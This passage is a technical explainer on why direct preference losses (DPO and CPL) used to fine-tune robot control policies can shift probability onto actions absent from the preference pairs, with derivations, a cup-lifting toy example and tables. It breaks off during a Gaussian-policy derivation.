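# Unseen actions in control policies trained with direct preference losses

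## How is a control policy trained on preferences, and what counts as an unseen action?

A control policy is a model that maps what a machine observes to a probability distribution over its next action. Engineers usually train a robot's policy on recordings of people doing the task, then fine-tune it on judgments that one movement was better than another. Direct preference losses train the policy on those comparisons without a separate reward model. The best known is direct preference optimization (DPO), which was developed for language models. Contrastive preference learning (CPL) is a related method designed for control. Both losses depend only on how probable the policy makes the better behaviour relative to the worse one. A policy can therefore fit the comparisons while shifting probability onto actions, such as a robot's physical movements, that appear in none of them.

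For a robot arm moving a cup from a table to a shelf, the state $s$ is what the policy receives at one moment: camera images, joint angles, and perhaps a written instruction. The action $a$ is a command, such as seven numbers (three for the gripper's displacement, three for its rotation, and one for how far it opens). The policy gives this command probability $\pi(a \mid s)$, or probability density if commands are continuous. Many current policies are vision-language-action (VLA) models, large models that turn images and an instruction into robot actions. They often predict an action chunk, a short sequence of future actions that the robot executes wholly or partly before the next observation. Everything that follows also applies when $a$ is a chunk.

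### From demonstrations to preference pairs

An operator first steers the arm through the task many times. Behaviour cloning then fits the policy to the recorded pairs of state and action by minimising

$$-\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\right],$$

where $\theta$ stands for the network's weights. The resulting policy lifts the cup roughly as the operator did, spills included. Engineers keep a frozen copy of it, the reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and go on training the other copy.

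The reference policy does not always imitate demonstrations. *Hy-Embodied-0.5-VLA* (2026), a robot-learning system, trains in rounds and uses the policy from each round as the reference for the next. After the first round, staying close to the reference no longer means staying close to what a person demonstrated.

The next step is to collect preference pairs, in which a judge sees two actions, $a^+$ and $a^-$, and prefers $a^+$. Roboticists can get such pairs in several ways without asking anyone to watch videos. If the arm starts to tilt the cup and the operator takes over, *PreferenceFlow* (2026) labels the operator's action as preferred to the robot's. *NORA-1.5* (2025) builds synthetic pairs for DPO from two scores, one from a learned model that predicts progress towards the goal and one from the distance to an expert's action. The standard DPO recipe draws both actions in a pair from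 the reference policy, but with a human correction, the preferred action may be one that the reference policy would hardly ever have produced.

### The DPO loss

The derivation, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) gave in *Direct Preference Optimization*, starts from a model of how the judge chooses. The Bradley-Terry model assigns each action a hidden reward $r(s,a)$ and makes the choice depend on the difference:

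$$P(a^+ \succ a^- \mid s) = \sigma\big(r(s,a^+) - r(s,a^-)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Adding the same constant to both rewards changes nothing.

Older methods fit a reward model to the pairs and then look for the policy that earns the most reward without straying far from the reference. For each state they maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}[r(s,a)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

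The KL divergence is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over actions drawn from $\pi$, and $\beta$ sets the price of departing from the reference. This problem has an exact solution. Define

$$\pi^*(a \mid s) = \frac{1}{Z(s)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)\,e^{r(s,a)/\beta},$$

where $Z(s)$ is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. With this definition the objective equals $\beta\log Z(s) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$. The first term does not depend on $\pi$, and the divergence is never negative and vanishes only when the two distributions coincide, so $\pi^*$ is the optimum.

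DPO runs this formula backwards. Taking logarithms gives the reward in terms of the optimal policy:

$$r(s,a) = \beta \log\frac{\pi^*(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)} + \beta\log Z(s).$$

Both actions in a pair share the state $s$, so $Z(s)$ cancels when this expression goes into the Bradley-Terry model. What remains mentions no reward at all. Replacing $\pi^*$ with the policy in training and taking the negative log-likelihood of the judge's choices yields the loss:

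$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a^+ \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a^+ \mid s)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a^- \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a^- \mid s)}\right)\right].$$

Each of the two terms inside is an implicit reward, $\hat r_\theta(s,a) = \beta\log\big(\pi_\theta(a \mid s)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)\big)$.

To illustrate the cancellation, suppose the arm has three options: a level lift, a tilted lift and a fast sweep. The reference policy gives them probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, their true rewards are 1, 0 and 0, and $\beta = 0.5$. The formula for $\pi^*$ then gives probabilities of about 0.88, 0.10 and 0.02. The implicit rewards of the two lifts are 0.28 and −0.72. These don't match the true rewards, but they also differ by exactly 1, so the predicted probability that the judge will choose the level lift over the tilted one is 73%.

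In this calculation the sweep lost probability because the full objective covers every action the policy might take. The DPO loss evaluates $\pi_\theta$ and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ only at the two actions of each pair, and many different policies can minimise it.

### The CPL loss

People watching a robot compare clips more often than single commands. A clip, or segment, is a sequence $\tau = (s_1,a_1,\dots,s_k,a_k)$. The two clips in a comparison may start from different states. Earlier work scored a clip by the sum of its rewards. An, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling*, doubt that people judge this way, since a viewer may attend to one part of a clip and ignore the rest. Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Preference Learning*, raise a sharper objection, which also applies to the cup example. If the only reward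 comes when the cup stands on the shelf, two clips that end before then both score zero, even if the arm moves towards the shelf in one and away from it in the other.

Their replacement is regret. Let $V^*(s)$ be the value that the best policy can expect from state $s$, and $Q^*(s,a)$ the value of taking action $a$ first and acting optimally afterwards. The regret of an action is $V^*(s) - Q^*(s,a)$, and its negative is the advantage $A^*(s,a)$. Moving away from the shelf has a cost in regret even when no reward is in sight. The judge's choice then depends on the difference in summed advantage, with later steps discounted by a factor $\gamma$:

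$$P(\tau^+ \succ \tau^-) = \sigma\Big(\sum_{\tau^+}\gamma^t A^*(s_t,a_t) - \sum_{\tau^-}\gamma^t A^*(s_t,a_t)\Big).$$

The step that removes the reward model comes from maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, in which the policy earns a bonus, weighted by $\alpha$, for keeping its choices random. There the optimal policy satisfies $A^*(s,a) = \alpha\log\pi^*(a \mid s)$. Substitution gives

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CPL}} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\Big(\alpha\sum_{\tau^+}\gamma^t\log\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t) - \alpha\sum_{\tau^-}\gamma^t\log\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\Big)\right].$$

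No reference policy appears in this basic form. Imitation enters only through the weights from which training starts.

DPO is the special case in which both segments have length one and begin in the same state. The task ends after that single action, so the advantage is $r(s,a) - V^*(s)$. The two copies of $V^*(s)$ cancel, which leaves the Bradley-Terry model. To get the DPO loss itself, we also replace the randomness bonus with a KL penalty towards $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The advantage then becomes $\alpha\log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, where $\alpha$ corresponds to $\beta$ in DPO. The same replacement gives a multi-step version of DPO for longer segments.

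The algebra is better established than the assumption that people compare by regret. Hejna and colleagues ran their main experiments on simulated manipulation tasks, with preference labels computed from a trained agent's estimate of regret. Good results there support the algorithm but don't test the assumption about people. Results with human labels were mixed. CPL scored 109.1 against 88.6 for the better reward-learning baseline on a simulated hopping task, but 48.3 against 76.6 on a walking task. Hejna and colleagues suspect that the low walking score was due to the labels, which a single person had produced by following rules fixed in advance.

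### How a policy represents actions

Both losses need $\log\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$, and the cost of computing it depends on the form of the policy's output.

Some VLA models write actions as tokens, the discrete symbols that a language model predicts. The survey *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026) gives RT-2 and OpenVLA as examples. Both divide the range of each number in a command into bins and represent each bin with a token. *Hermite Curves as Trajectory Priors for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) explains that the probability of a chunk is then a product of token probabilities, each conditional on the tokens before it, and that simple binning needs one token per number per time step. Eight steps of the cup arm's seven numbers make 56 tokens, so the chunk's log-probability is a sum of 56 terms. A tokenizer called FAST shortens the sequence by compressing the chunk first.

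A Gaussian policy outputs a mean command $\mu_\theta(s)$ and spreads probability around it. With a fixed width $h$,

$$\log\pi_\theta(a \mid s) = -\frac{\lVert a - \mu_\theta(s)\rVert^2}{2h^2} + \text{constant}.$$

The density falls quickly with distance but never reaches zero, so no command is impossible. Other policies output a single command with no spread. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, notes that a network trained on absolute error converges to the median of the demonstrated values for each number in the command. This can already produce a movement nobody demonstrated. If half the demonstrations go past a bottle 5 cm to its left and half go past it 5 cm to its right, every offset in between minimises the error, including the one that runs into the bottle. A policy with no spread also has no density, which DPO requires. An and colleagues avoid this requirement by comparing segments by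 the average distance between the policy's actions and the recorded ones, which can be computed from samples alone.

Diffusion and flow-matching policies handle the bottle better, because they can represent both routes. A flow-matching policy starts from random noise and applies a learned velocity $v_\theta$ in small steps,

$$a_{t+\delta} = a_t + \delta\,v_\theta(s, a_t, t),$$

until the noise has become a command at $t=1$. Drawing an action is cheap. Computing the probability of a given action is not, and preference methods for these policies use the error of the training objective as a stand-in, as *FlowPRO* (2026) does.

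### What "unseen" means in a continuous space

If "unseen" means that an action does not exactly match any stored action, then almost every sample from a continuous distribution is unseen. Representing actions as tokens does not solve this problem, because 56 tokens with 256 possible values each allow about $10^{135}$ chunks, and any dataset contains only a tiny fraction of them. The definition of "unseen" therefore needs a tolerance for how far an action can be from a stored one and still count as seen.

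Researchers in offline reinforcement learning, which learns from a fixed log of behaviour, have worked for years on how to define an unseen action. *Adaptive Neighborhood-Constrained Q Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Mao, Qu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three sets of acceptable actions in a state. The sample set contains only the recorded actions. The support set contains every action whose density exceeds a threshold under the behaviour policy, the process that generated the data: $\pi_\beta(a \mid s) > \epsilon$. The neighbourhood set contains every action within distance $\epsilon$ of a recorded one.

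A density threshold follows the shape of the data but requires an accurate model of the behaviour policy, which nobody observes directly. A distance threshold needs no such model, but it requires a choice of how many degrees of wrist rotation count as much as a centimetre of travel. The two methods can also classify the same action differently. The straight path through the bottle lies 5 cm from each demonstrated route, so a 6 cm radius counts it as seen, while a threshold on a good two-route density model counts it as unseen.

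Mao and colleagues prove that, with enough samples, the neighbourhoods cover nearly all of the true support and little outside it. In their bound, halving the radius multiplies the sufficient number of samples by at least $2^d$ for an action of $d$ numbers, which is 128 for one command of the cup arm and about $7\times10^{16}$ for an eight-step chunk. Real movements probably vary along far fewer than $d$ directions, but a small radius around chunks will still exclude plenty of sensible behaviour. The theorem also assumes many samples from one state, whereas a robot with cameras hardly ever sees the same image twice, so in practice "recorded in this state" has to mean recorded in similar states.

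Whether an action counts as unseen depends as much on the similarity of states as on the distance between actions. *Dual Alignment Maximin Optimization for Offline Model-based RL* (2025) describes an out-of-distribution action as one that the behaviour policy would not choose in that state. For example, opening the gripper is routine above the shelf, but the same seven-number action may be unseen when the arm is still carrying the cup halfway to the shelf.

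Here an unseen action is one that, in the given state, lies far from every action in the preference pairs. Whether the demonstrations cover it is a separate matter. With the gripper holding the cup just below the shelf, the cases look like this:

| Example | Where the action lies | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Level lift (preferred) or lift with 20° of tilt (rejected) | In a preference pair | Seen |
| Slow detour around a bottle | Only in the demonstrations, far from the pairs | Unseen, covered by demonstrations |
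| Level lift, 2 mm per second faster | New, but close to recorded data | Seen if the neighbour is in a pair; otherwise unseen but covered |
| 90° wrist turn at full speed | New, and far from all data | Unseen and uncovered |

The training recipe determines how many actions fall into each row. Hejna and colleagues ran behaviour cloning on the segments in the preference data, so no action was covered by demonstrations alone. An and colleagues trained a predictor on 100 to 500 human comparisons and used it to label pairs from a much larger unlabelled dataset, which moved many actions that no person had judged into the first row.

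Being unseen is also different from being improbable under a policy. *PrefPI* (Rho, Kim and colleagues, 2026) defines a policy's effective support as the set of trajectories whose density under the policy is at least some small threshold. Because a neural network generalises, the reference policy's effective support can include movements that no one demonstrated. Training can later change that support while the data stay the same.

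### Unseen actions and unseen states

A state can also be unseen, meaning absent from the training data. If someone knocks the table and the cup rolls onto its side, the arm faces an unseen state even though it has done nothing unusual. An unfamiliar starting position can have the same effect, and so can chance in how the world responds to a familiar action, as *Dual Alignment Maximin Optimization for Offline Model-based RL* notes. The policy can also cause an unseen state by taking an unseen action in a state that the data cover, and this is how preference training can lead to unseen states. For example, one sharp wrist turn from a familiar position spills the cup, and the arm then has no nearby recorded actions to compare with its next command. With action chunks, the robot may execute the wrist turn and several more commands before its next camera image.

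## Why can the loss be satisfied by a policy that favours unseen actions?

Direct preference losses depend on ratios between the probabilities of recorded actions, and a ratio stays the same when both probabilities shrink together. Hejna and colleagues show the consequence with one state and three actions, which can stand for the cup arm's level lift, tilted lift and fast sweep. The judge compares only the two lifts, and chooses the level one $c_1$ times and the tilted one $c_2$ times. Writing $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$ for the probabilities of the two lifts, the CPL loss is

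$$-c_1\log\sigma\left(\alpha\log\frac{\pi_1}{\pi_2}\right) - c_2\log\sigma\left(\alpha\log\frac{\pi_2}{\pi_1}\right).$$

The loss reaches its minimum when $\alpha\log(\pi_1/\pi_2) = \log(c_1/c_2)$. With equal votes, this only requires the two lifts to be equally probable. The policies $(0.5, 0.5, 0)$ and $(0.1, 0.1, 0.8)$ both meet this requirement and have a loss of $\log 2 \approx 0.69$ per comparison, the lowest possible average on evenly split votes. Yet the second policy performs the sweep, which nobody judged, four times out of five. A controller that always executes the most probable action would perform only the sweep. Even a thousand more votes between the two lifts would not constrain the sweep's probability.

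*C2-DPO* (2025) points out that there are two probabilities to learn but only one equation. The optimal policies therefore lie on a line, which runs down to the point where both probabilities are zero. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) adapts the example to DPO and lists this end point, $(0, 0, 1)$, among the minimisers. The loss is undefined there because it contains $\log 0 - \log 0$, so the end point makes sense only as the limit of policies $(\epsilon, \epsilon, 1-2\epsilon)$, whose loss equals $\log 2$ for every positive $\epsilon$.

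### The general result

Three actions and two votes might seem too special to matter, but the argument carries over to whole datasets. Collect the log-probabilities of all actions in all states into one long vector $\ell$. For comparison $i$, build a vector $x_i$ of the same length. Its entry is $+\gamma^t$ where the preferred clip takes that action in that state at step $t$, $-\gamma^t$ where the rejected clip does, and zero everywhere else. The CPL loss becomes

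$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_i \log\sigma\left(\alpha\, x_i^\top \ell\right).$$

This is logistic regression, with $\ell$ as the weights and the comparison vectors as the rows of the data matrix $X$. Adding any vector $u$ in the null space of $X$ to $\ell$ leaves every term of the loss unchanged, because $Xu = 0$.

The Hessian of the loss is $\alpha^2 X^\top D X$, where $D$ is diagonal with positive entries $\sigma_i(1-\sigma_i)$ and $\sigma_i$ is the predicted probability for comparison $i$. The Hessian is never negative in any direction, so the loss is convex in $\ell$. But it is zero along the null space of $X$, so the loss is not strictly convex and can have more than one minimiser. One simulated dataset from Hejna and colleagues contained 20,000 clips of 64 steps, or 1.28 million recorded steps if none overlap. It had 10,000 comparisons, each of which supplies one row of $X$.

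For DPO, the entries of the comparison vectors are $+1$ and $-1$, and $\ell - \ell_{\text{ref}}$ replaces $\ell$. As Rafailov and colleagues point out, none of this depends on the logistic function. Two related methods, IPO and SLiC, apply a squared loss and a hinge loss, respectively, to the same difference of implicit rewards, and they have the same null space.

There is one complication. Log-probabilities can't change freely, because the probabilities in each state must sum to one. If $u$ lowers the probabilities of recorded actions, something else has to take up the difference. Rafailov and colleagues therefore state two conditions:

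1. The null space contains a non-zero change that affects only recorded actions.
2. Every state has at least one action that is absent from the data.

If both hold, infinitely many policies minimise the loss while placing weight on unseen actions. The proof starts from a minimiser $\hat\pi$ and applies a change $u$ of the kind in condition 1, chosen so that the affected probabilities still leave room for an absent action $a'$. It then gives $a'$ whatever is missing, by adding

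$$v(s,a') = \log\Big(1 - \sum_{a\neq a'}\hat\pi(a \mid s)\,e^{u(s,a)}\Big) - \log\hat\pi(a' \mid s)$$

to its log-probability. Since $a'$ appears in no comparison, its column in $X$ contains only zeros, and $v$ is in the null space too. The new policy sums to one and has the same loss.

Condition 2 is trivially met for a robot with some $10^{135}$ possible action chunks. Condition 1 always holds for DPO, although Rafailov and colleagues describe it as harder to meet and offer conflicting preferences as one way to do so. Each comparison vector in DPO has one $+1$ and one $-1$, so subtracting the same constant from the log-probability of every recorded action leaves the loss unchanged. The constant also cancels in CPL if the two clips have equal length, because the discount factors on both sides add up to the same total. An engineer could therefore multiply the probability of every recorded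 action by 0.2, in every state, without changing the loss, and at least 80% of the probability in each state would then be on actions that appear in no pair. Conflicting preferences matter because they can ensure that there is a minimiser to start from.

This also qualifies one advantage that Hejna and colleagues claim for CPL. A reward model can add a constant to all its rewards without changing any predicted preference, and they argue that a policy can't do the same because its probabilities would no longer sum to one. That is true when the constant is added to the log-probabilities of all actions, but a policy can subtract a constant from those of the recorded actions alone, as long as some unseen action can take up the probability they lose.

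Their construction is for discrete actions, with every probability free to move separately. A Gaussian policy is far more rigid, since it can't grow a second peak on some remote command. Its loss has flat directions all the same. With a fixed width $h$ and a mean command $\mu$,

$$\log\pi(a^+ \mid s) - \log\pi(a^- \mid s) = \frac{(a^+ - a^-)\cdot\mu}{h^2} + \text{constant},$$

so only the part of $\mu$ along the line from $a^-$ to $a^+$ affects the loss. For one pair of seven-number commands, that leaves six directions free. Suppose the level and tilted lifts both raise the gripper straight up and differ only in wrist rotation, and that $h$ corresponds to 1 cm of travel. Moving the mean from no sideways travel to 5 cm left divides the density of both lifts by $e^{12.5}$, or about 270,000. The loss stays exactly the same, even if there is a bottle on the left.

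### When the votes all go one way

With $c_2 = 0$, meaning that the judge always chose the level lift, the loss per comparison simplifies to

$$\log\left(1 + \left(\frac{\pi_2}{\pi_1}\right)^{\alpha}\right).$$

The loss falls towards zero as the ratio $\pi_1/\pi_2$ grows. A policy that gives every action positive probability, as a softmax output does, can always lower the loss further, so no minimiser exists and we can only compare policies whose loss could still fall. Take the policies $(0.990, 0.0099, 0)$ and $(0.01, 0.0001, 0.9899)$. Up to rounding, the level lift is 100 times as probable as the tilted lift in both, so with $\alpha = 1$ both have a loss of about 0.00995. But the first policy nearly always lifts the cup level, while the second does so once in a hundred attempts.

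The loss can even be lower for the worse policy. The policy $(0.001, 0.000001, 0.998999)$ performs the preferred action once in a thousand attempts, but its ratio of preferred to rejected probability is 1,000, so its loss is about a tenth of the loss of the policy that behaves well.

Votes are probably unanimous for most pairs in robotics, because continuous commands hardly ever repeat exactly, most pairs get a single label, and an operator's correction always counts as the preferred action. In *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024) analyse data of this kind for language models. They assume that no response occurs in more than one pair and that each response has its own adjustable parameter. The global optima are then the policies that give rejected responses zero total probability and every preferred response a probability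 above zero. The preferred responses' probabilities can be arbitrarily small, so nearly all the probability can go to responses outside the training set. Fisch and colleagues note that raising $\beta$ can slow the optimiser's progress towards a degenerate solution but can't stop it from reaching one.

*Rethinking DPO* (Cho, Oh et al., 2025) plots the DPO loss for a reference policy that gives the preferred response a probability of 0.4 and the rejected one 0.1. The loss is lowest when the rejected response has almost no probability, whatever the probability of the preferred one.

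### Why the KL penalty does not prevent it

An obvious objection is that DPO comes from an objective with a KL penalty, which is supposed to keep the policy near the reference. The exact optimum $\pi^*$ only rescales the reference probabilities, so an action with zero probability under the reference also has zero probability under $\pi^*$, however large its (finite) reward. An action that is very improbable under the reference needs a very large reward to become common under $\pi^*$.

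The objection holds for the full objective but not for the DPO loss. The objective's KL term averages over actions drawn from the policy itself, so if the policy starts to sweep, the sweeps enter the average. The DPO loss has no such average, and the normalising constant $Z(s)$, which was the only link between the recorded actions and all the others, cancelled in the derivation.

The earlier cup example, with true rewards of 1, 0 and 0 and $\beta = 0.5$, shows the difference. Here we assume that the judge always chooses the level lift.

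| Policy | Level lift | Tilted lift | Fast sweep | DPO loss | KL from reference | Full objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.69 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Exact optimum $\pi^*$ | 0.88 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.31 | 0.33 | 0.72 |
| Mostly level lift | 0.990 | 0.0099 | 0 | 0.11 | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| Mostly sweep | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.9899 | 0.11 | 2.23 | −1.10 |

The sweeping policy does far worse on the full objective than the reference policy it started from, but on the DPO loss it does as well as the policy that lifts the cup level, and better than $\pi^*$.

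The sweeping policy is also the exact KL-penalised optimum for a different reward. Its implicit rewards are −1.96 for the level lift, −4.15 for the tilted lift and 1.15 for the sweep. A judge who valued the sweep 3.1 points above the level lift would want this policy. The data can't rule out that preference, because nobody asked the judge about the sweep. Hejna and colleagues prove that CPL always yields the optimal policy for some reward function, but that guarantee is weak here. Their stronger theorem, that CPL recovers the judge's own optimal policy, assumes unlimited preferences over all possible segments.

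Guo, Li and Chen (2025), in *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types*, work out where the penalty goes missing. Let $d$ be the implicit reward of the preferred action minus that of the rejected one. For a single pair, their decomposition comes down to the identity

$$-\log\sigma(d) = -\frac{d}{2} + \mathrm{KL}\big(\mathcal{B}(\tfrac12)\,\|\,\mathcal{B}(\sigma(d))\big) + \log 2,$$

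where $\mathcal{B}(p)$ is a coin that lands heads with probability $p$. The term $-d/2$ favours a wider gap between the two implicit rewards. The KL term penalises any gap at all, and it is the same whichever action the judge preferred. If training pairs came from a distribution that covered every action, this term would vanish for all pairs only when all implicit rewards were equal, which means only when the policy was identical to the reference. It would be a real tether. Computed on the labelled pairs alone, it holds those pairs together and has no effect on the sweep.

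Guo and colleagues also prove that if an optimum exists with the complete term, it multiplies the reference policy's probability for every unlabelled action by the same factor. The factor is larger for actions that won more often than they lost, and smaller for actions that lost more often than they won. The policy could then no longer single out one unlabelled action and shift probability onto it.

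Two things weaken any protection the reference policy might still offer. Gaussian and softmax policies give every action a nonzero probability, and the survey *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) notes that the implicit reward is a poor measure of quality where the reference probability is small. The mismatch between loss and objective also occurs in less extreme policies. *Preference learning made easy* (2025) compares two policies over three possible responses. The policy with the better DPO loss (0.59 against 0.64) wins less often against the original model and has a slightly higher KL divergence (0.87 against 0.86).

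### Would a separate reward model help?

The older approach fits a reward model first, then commonly uses PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, to improve the policy. Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) prove in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* that the policies this method can produce are a proper subset of those that minimise the DPO loss.

DPO can learn any policy that an ideal PPO run can. If a reward model $r$ fits the preference pairs as well as possible, ideal PPO turns it into the policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{r/\beta}/Z$. The implicit rewards of this policy equal the learned rewards up to a constant, so its DPO loss equals the reward model's loss, which is already at its minimum. DPO can therefore make any mistake that PPO can make by exploiting the reward model.

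A counterexample shows that the converse fails. The reference policy is $(0.5, 0.5, 0)$, and the data contain one pair, with action 1 preferred to action 2. If $a$ and $b$ are their new probabilities, the DPO loss is $\log(1 + (b/a)^\beta)$, which is zero whenever $b = 0$ and $a$ is positive. Exact zeros are allowed here, so minimisers exist. The policy $(0.1, 0, 0.9)$ has zero loss, although its KL divergence from the reference is infinite. PPO would give $(1, 0, 0)$, because it can't assign probability to an action that the reference policy never takes.

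The theorem is correct, but its strictness depends on that exact zero. Suppose the reference policy gives action 3 a probability of one in a million, and $\beta$ is 0.1. The pairs constrain the learned reward of action 3 no more than they constrain its probability under DPO. If the reward model happens to score it about 1.5 above action 1, the exact KL-penalised optimum also makes it nine times as probable as action 1. For policies that give every action some probability, the two sets of solutions are essentially the same.

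DPO and PPO can still differ in practice. Xu and colleagues trained small networks on eight prompts with eight possible responses each, using preference pairs that covered only some of the combinations. DPO raised the probability of one uncovered response from 0.11 to 0.23. The reward model also wrongly gave high scores to some uncovered responses, but PPO kept their probabilities low. They attribute this to PPO generating responses beyond the preference data during training, so that the KL penalty applies to those responses too. This is one toy problem, and a large enough error in the reward model would overcome the penalty.

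In control tasks, the extra sampling also requires a lot of interaction with the environment. In the simulated manipulation experiments of Hejna and colleagues, PPO used 3.84 million additional state-action pairs collected online and still did not consistently beat CPL. Collecting each of those pairs on a physical arm would require moving the arm.

### Allowed is not the same as chosen

The null-space argument shows that bad policies can have the same loss as good ones, but not that training finds the bad ones, and in the simplest setting training doesn't. Suppose the policy is a softmax over three adjustable scores, one for each of the cup arm's options, with starting probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. When the judge always prefers the level lift, gradient descent raises that lift's score, lowers the tilted lift's score by the same amount and leaves the sweep's score unchanged. By the time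 the level lift is 100 times as probable as the tilted one, the sweep's probability has dropped from 0.1 to about 0.02.

The policy that sweeps 99% of the time would have had the same loss, but training produced a different one. In a neural network, however, the scores for different actions depend on shared parameters, so an update meant for the two lifts can also change the score for the sweep, and the loss does not correct that change.

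## What pushes probability onto unseen actions during training?

For a single pair, gradient descent on the DPO loss moves the policy's weights in the direction

$$\beta\,\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(s,a^-)-\hat r_\theta(s,a^+)\big)\Big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a^+\mid s)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a^-\mid s)\Big].$$

In the original DPO paper, Rafailov and colleagues explain intuitively that the update makes the preferred response more likely and the rejected one less likely. The gradient term for each response would have that effect on its own, but both terms change the same weights. The effect on other actions depends on how those weights link them to the preferred and rejected responses.

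The factor in front of the bracket controls how long the push lasts. It starts at $\beta/2$ and shrinks only as the gap between the two implicit rewards grows. When $\beta$ is small, the log-probabilities have to change a lot before that gap is large.

### Derivation: a separate score for each action

In a softmax policy with a separate score, or logit, for each action, training changes only the logits of the two actions in the preference pair, by equal and opposite amounts. The probability of an unseen action can still rise for a while.

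Let the preferred, rejected and unseen actions start at 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3. A human correction often looks like this, since the robot's own action was likelier under its policy than the operator's. After the preferred logit has risen by $\delta$ and the rejected logit has fallen by $\delta$,

$$\pi(\text{unseen}) = \frac{0.3}{0.2\,e^{\delta} + 0.5\,e^{-\delta} + 0.3}.$$

The unseen action's probability rises from 0.3 to a peak at $\delta \approx 0.46$, where the preferred and rejected actions are equally probable. It is 0.32 at $\delta = 0.5$ and returns to 0.3 at $\delta \approx 0.92$, where the preferred and rejected actions have swapped their starting probabilities. It then keeps falling, reaching 0.16 at $\delta = 2$. The preferred action's probability increases throughout.

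So with a plain table of scores, an unseen action does not gain probability for long. If the preferred action is more likely from the start, as in the earlier cup example, the unseen action never gains any. For the shift to last, the actions' scores must change together.

### Derivation: actions that share a feature

Now let the policy score actions by a single feature, the commanded speed. The rejected lift runs at 10 cm per second, the preferred lift at 20, and an unseen lift at 30. Counting in steps of 10 above the slowest, the feature $\phi$ is 0, 1 and 2. The reference policy gives the three lifts probabilities of 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02, and training adjusts one weight $w$:

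$$\pi(a) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(a)\,e^{w\,\phi(a)}.$$

The preferred lift is faster than the rejected one, so every update raises $w$. Each unit increase in $w$ adds 1 to the preferred lift's logit but 2 to the unseen lift's.

| Weight $w$ | Rejected (10 cm/s) | Preferred (20 cm/s) | Unseen (30 cm/s) | DPO loss at $\beta = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.02 | 0.69 |
| 1.6 | 0.14 | 0.71 | 0.14 | 0.62 |
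| 3.2 | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.55 |
| 5 | 0.001 | 0.14 | 0.86 | 0.47 |

Training raises the probability of the preferred lift, as the engineer wanted, until the weight reaches about 1.6. After that the preferred lift loses probability, and by $w = 5$ the arm lifts at the unjudged speed six times out of seven. The loss keeps falling throughout. At this point, with $\beta = 0.1$, the gradient on $w$ is still about three quarters of its initial strength, so training is far from finished. With $\beta = 1$ it would have almost stopped.

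A neural network has some parameters that are shared between actions and others that mainly affect one action. Suppose the preferred lift's own score rises by $c$ for every unit of $w$. Its logit then grows by $1 + c$ while the unseen lift's grows by 2, so the unseen lift ends up with the higher logit only if $c$ is below 1. Whether a real policy extrapolates therefore depends on how much of its learning goes into shared features.

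Fisch and colleagues prove a similar result for a policy that treats a response as an unordered bag of tokens, with one score per token. If the preferred and rejected responses have the same length, DPO moves probability from the preferred response towards one that only repeats a single token, the one whose count in the preferred response most exceeds its count in the rejected one. Suppose a policy outputs chunks of three commands, each "up", "left" or "right", and the preferred chunk is "up, up, left" and the rejected one "up, left, left". Under uniform starting scores, each of the 27 possible chunks has a probability of 3.7%. Training raises the score of "up" and lowers that of "left" by the same amount. Once each has moved by 2, "up, up, up" has a probability of 65%, and the preferred chunk has dropped to 1.2% because it contains a "left".

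Answer length in language models behaves somewhat like speed in the speed example. In their study of overoptimization, Rafailov and colleagues trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, then measured how well a summary's length predicted its implicit reward. Length predicted it far better in the smallest model than in the larger two, and better under tight KL budgets than under loose ones. They suggest that a model with limited capacity extrapolates along the simplest features available. Speed would be such a feature for a robot, though they didn't test that.

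### Derivation: a Gaussian policy

For a Gaussian policy of fixed width, extrapolation follows from the formula for the density alone. Let the arm pass a bottle, and let $a$ be its sideways distance from the bottle in centimetres. The reference policy has mean $\mu_{\text{ref}}$, the trained policy has mean $\mu$, and both have width $h$. Subtracting the two log-densities gives the implicit reward

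$$\hat r(a) = \frac{\beta(\mu-\mu_{\text{ref}})}{h^2}\left(a - \frac{\mu+\mu_{\text{ref}}}{2}\right),$$

which is a straight line in $a$. As soon as the mean has moved outward, every further centimetre from the bottle has a higher implicit reward than the last.

Suppose the judge compares two paths that lie a distance $g$ apart and always prefers the wider one. The difference between their implicit rewards is $\beta(\mu-\mu_{\text{ref}})\,g/h^2$. The loss falls as this difference grows, so the mean runs past the preferred path without limit. If only a share $p$ of the votes goes to the wider path, the loss has a minimum where the difference equals $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, or

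$$\mu - \mu_{\text{ref}} = \frac{h^2}{\beta\,g}\,\log\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

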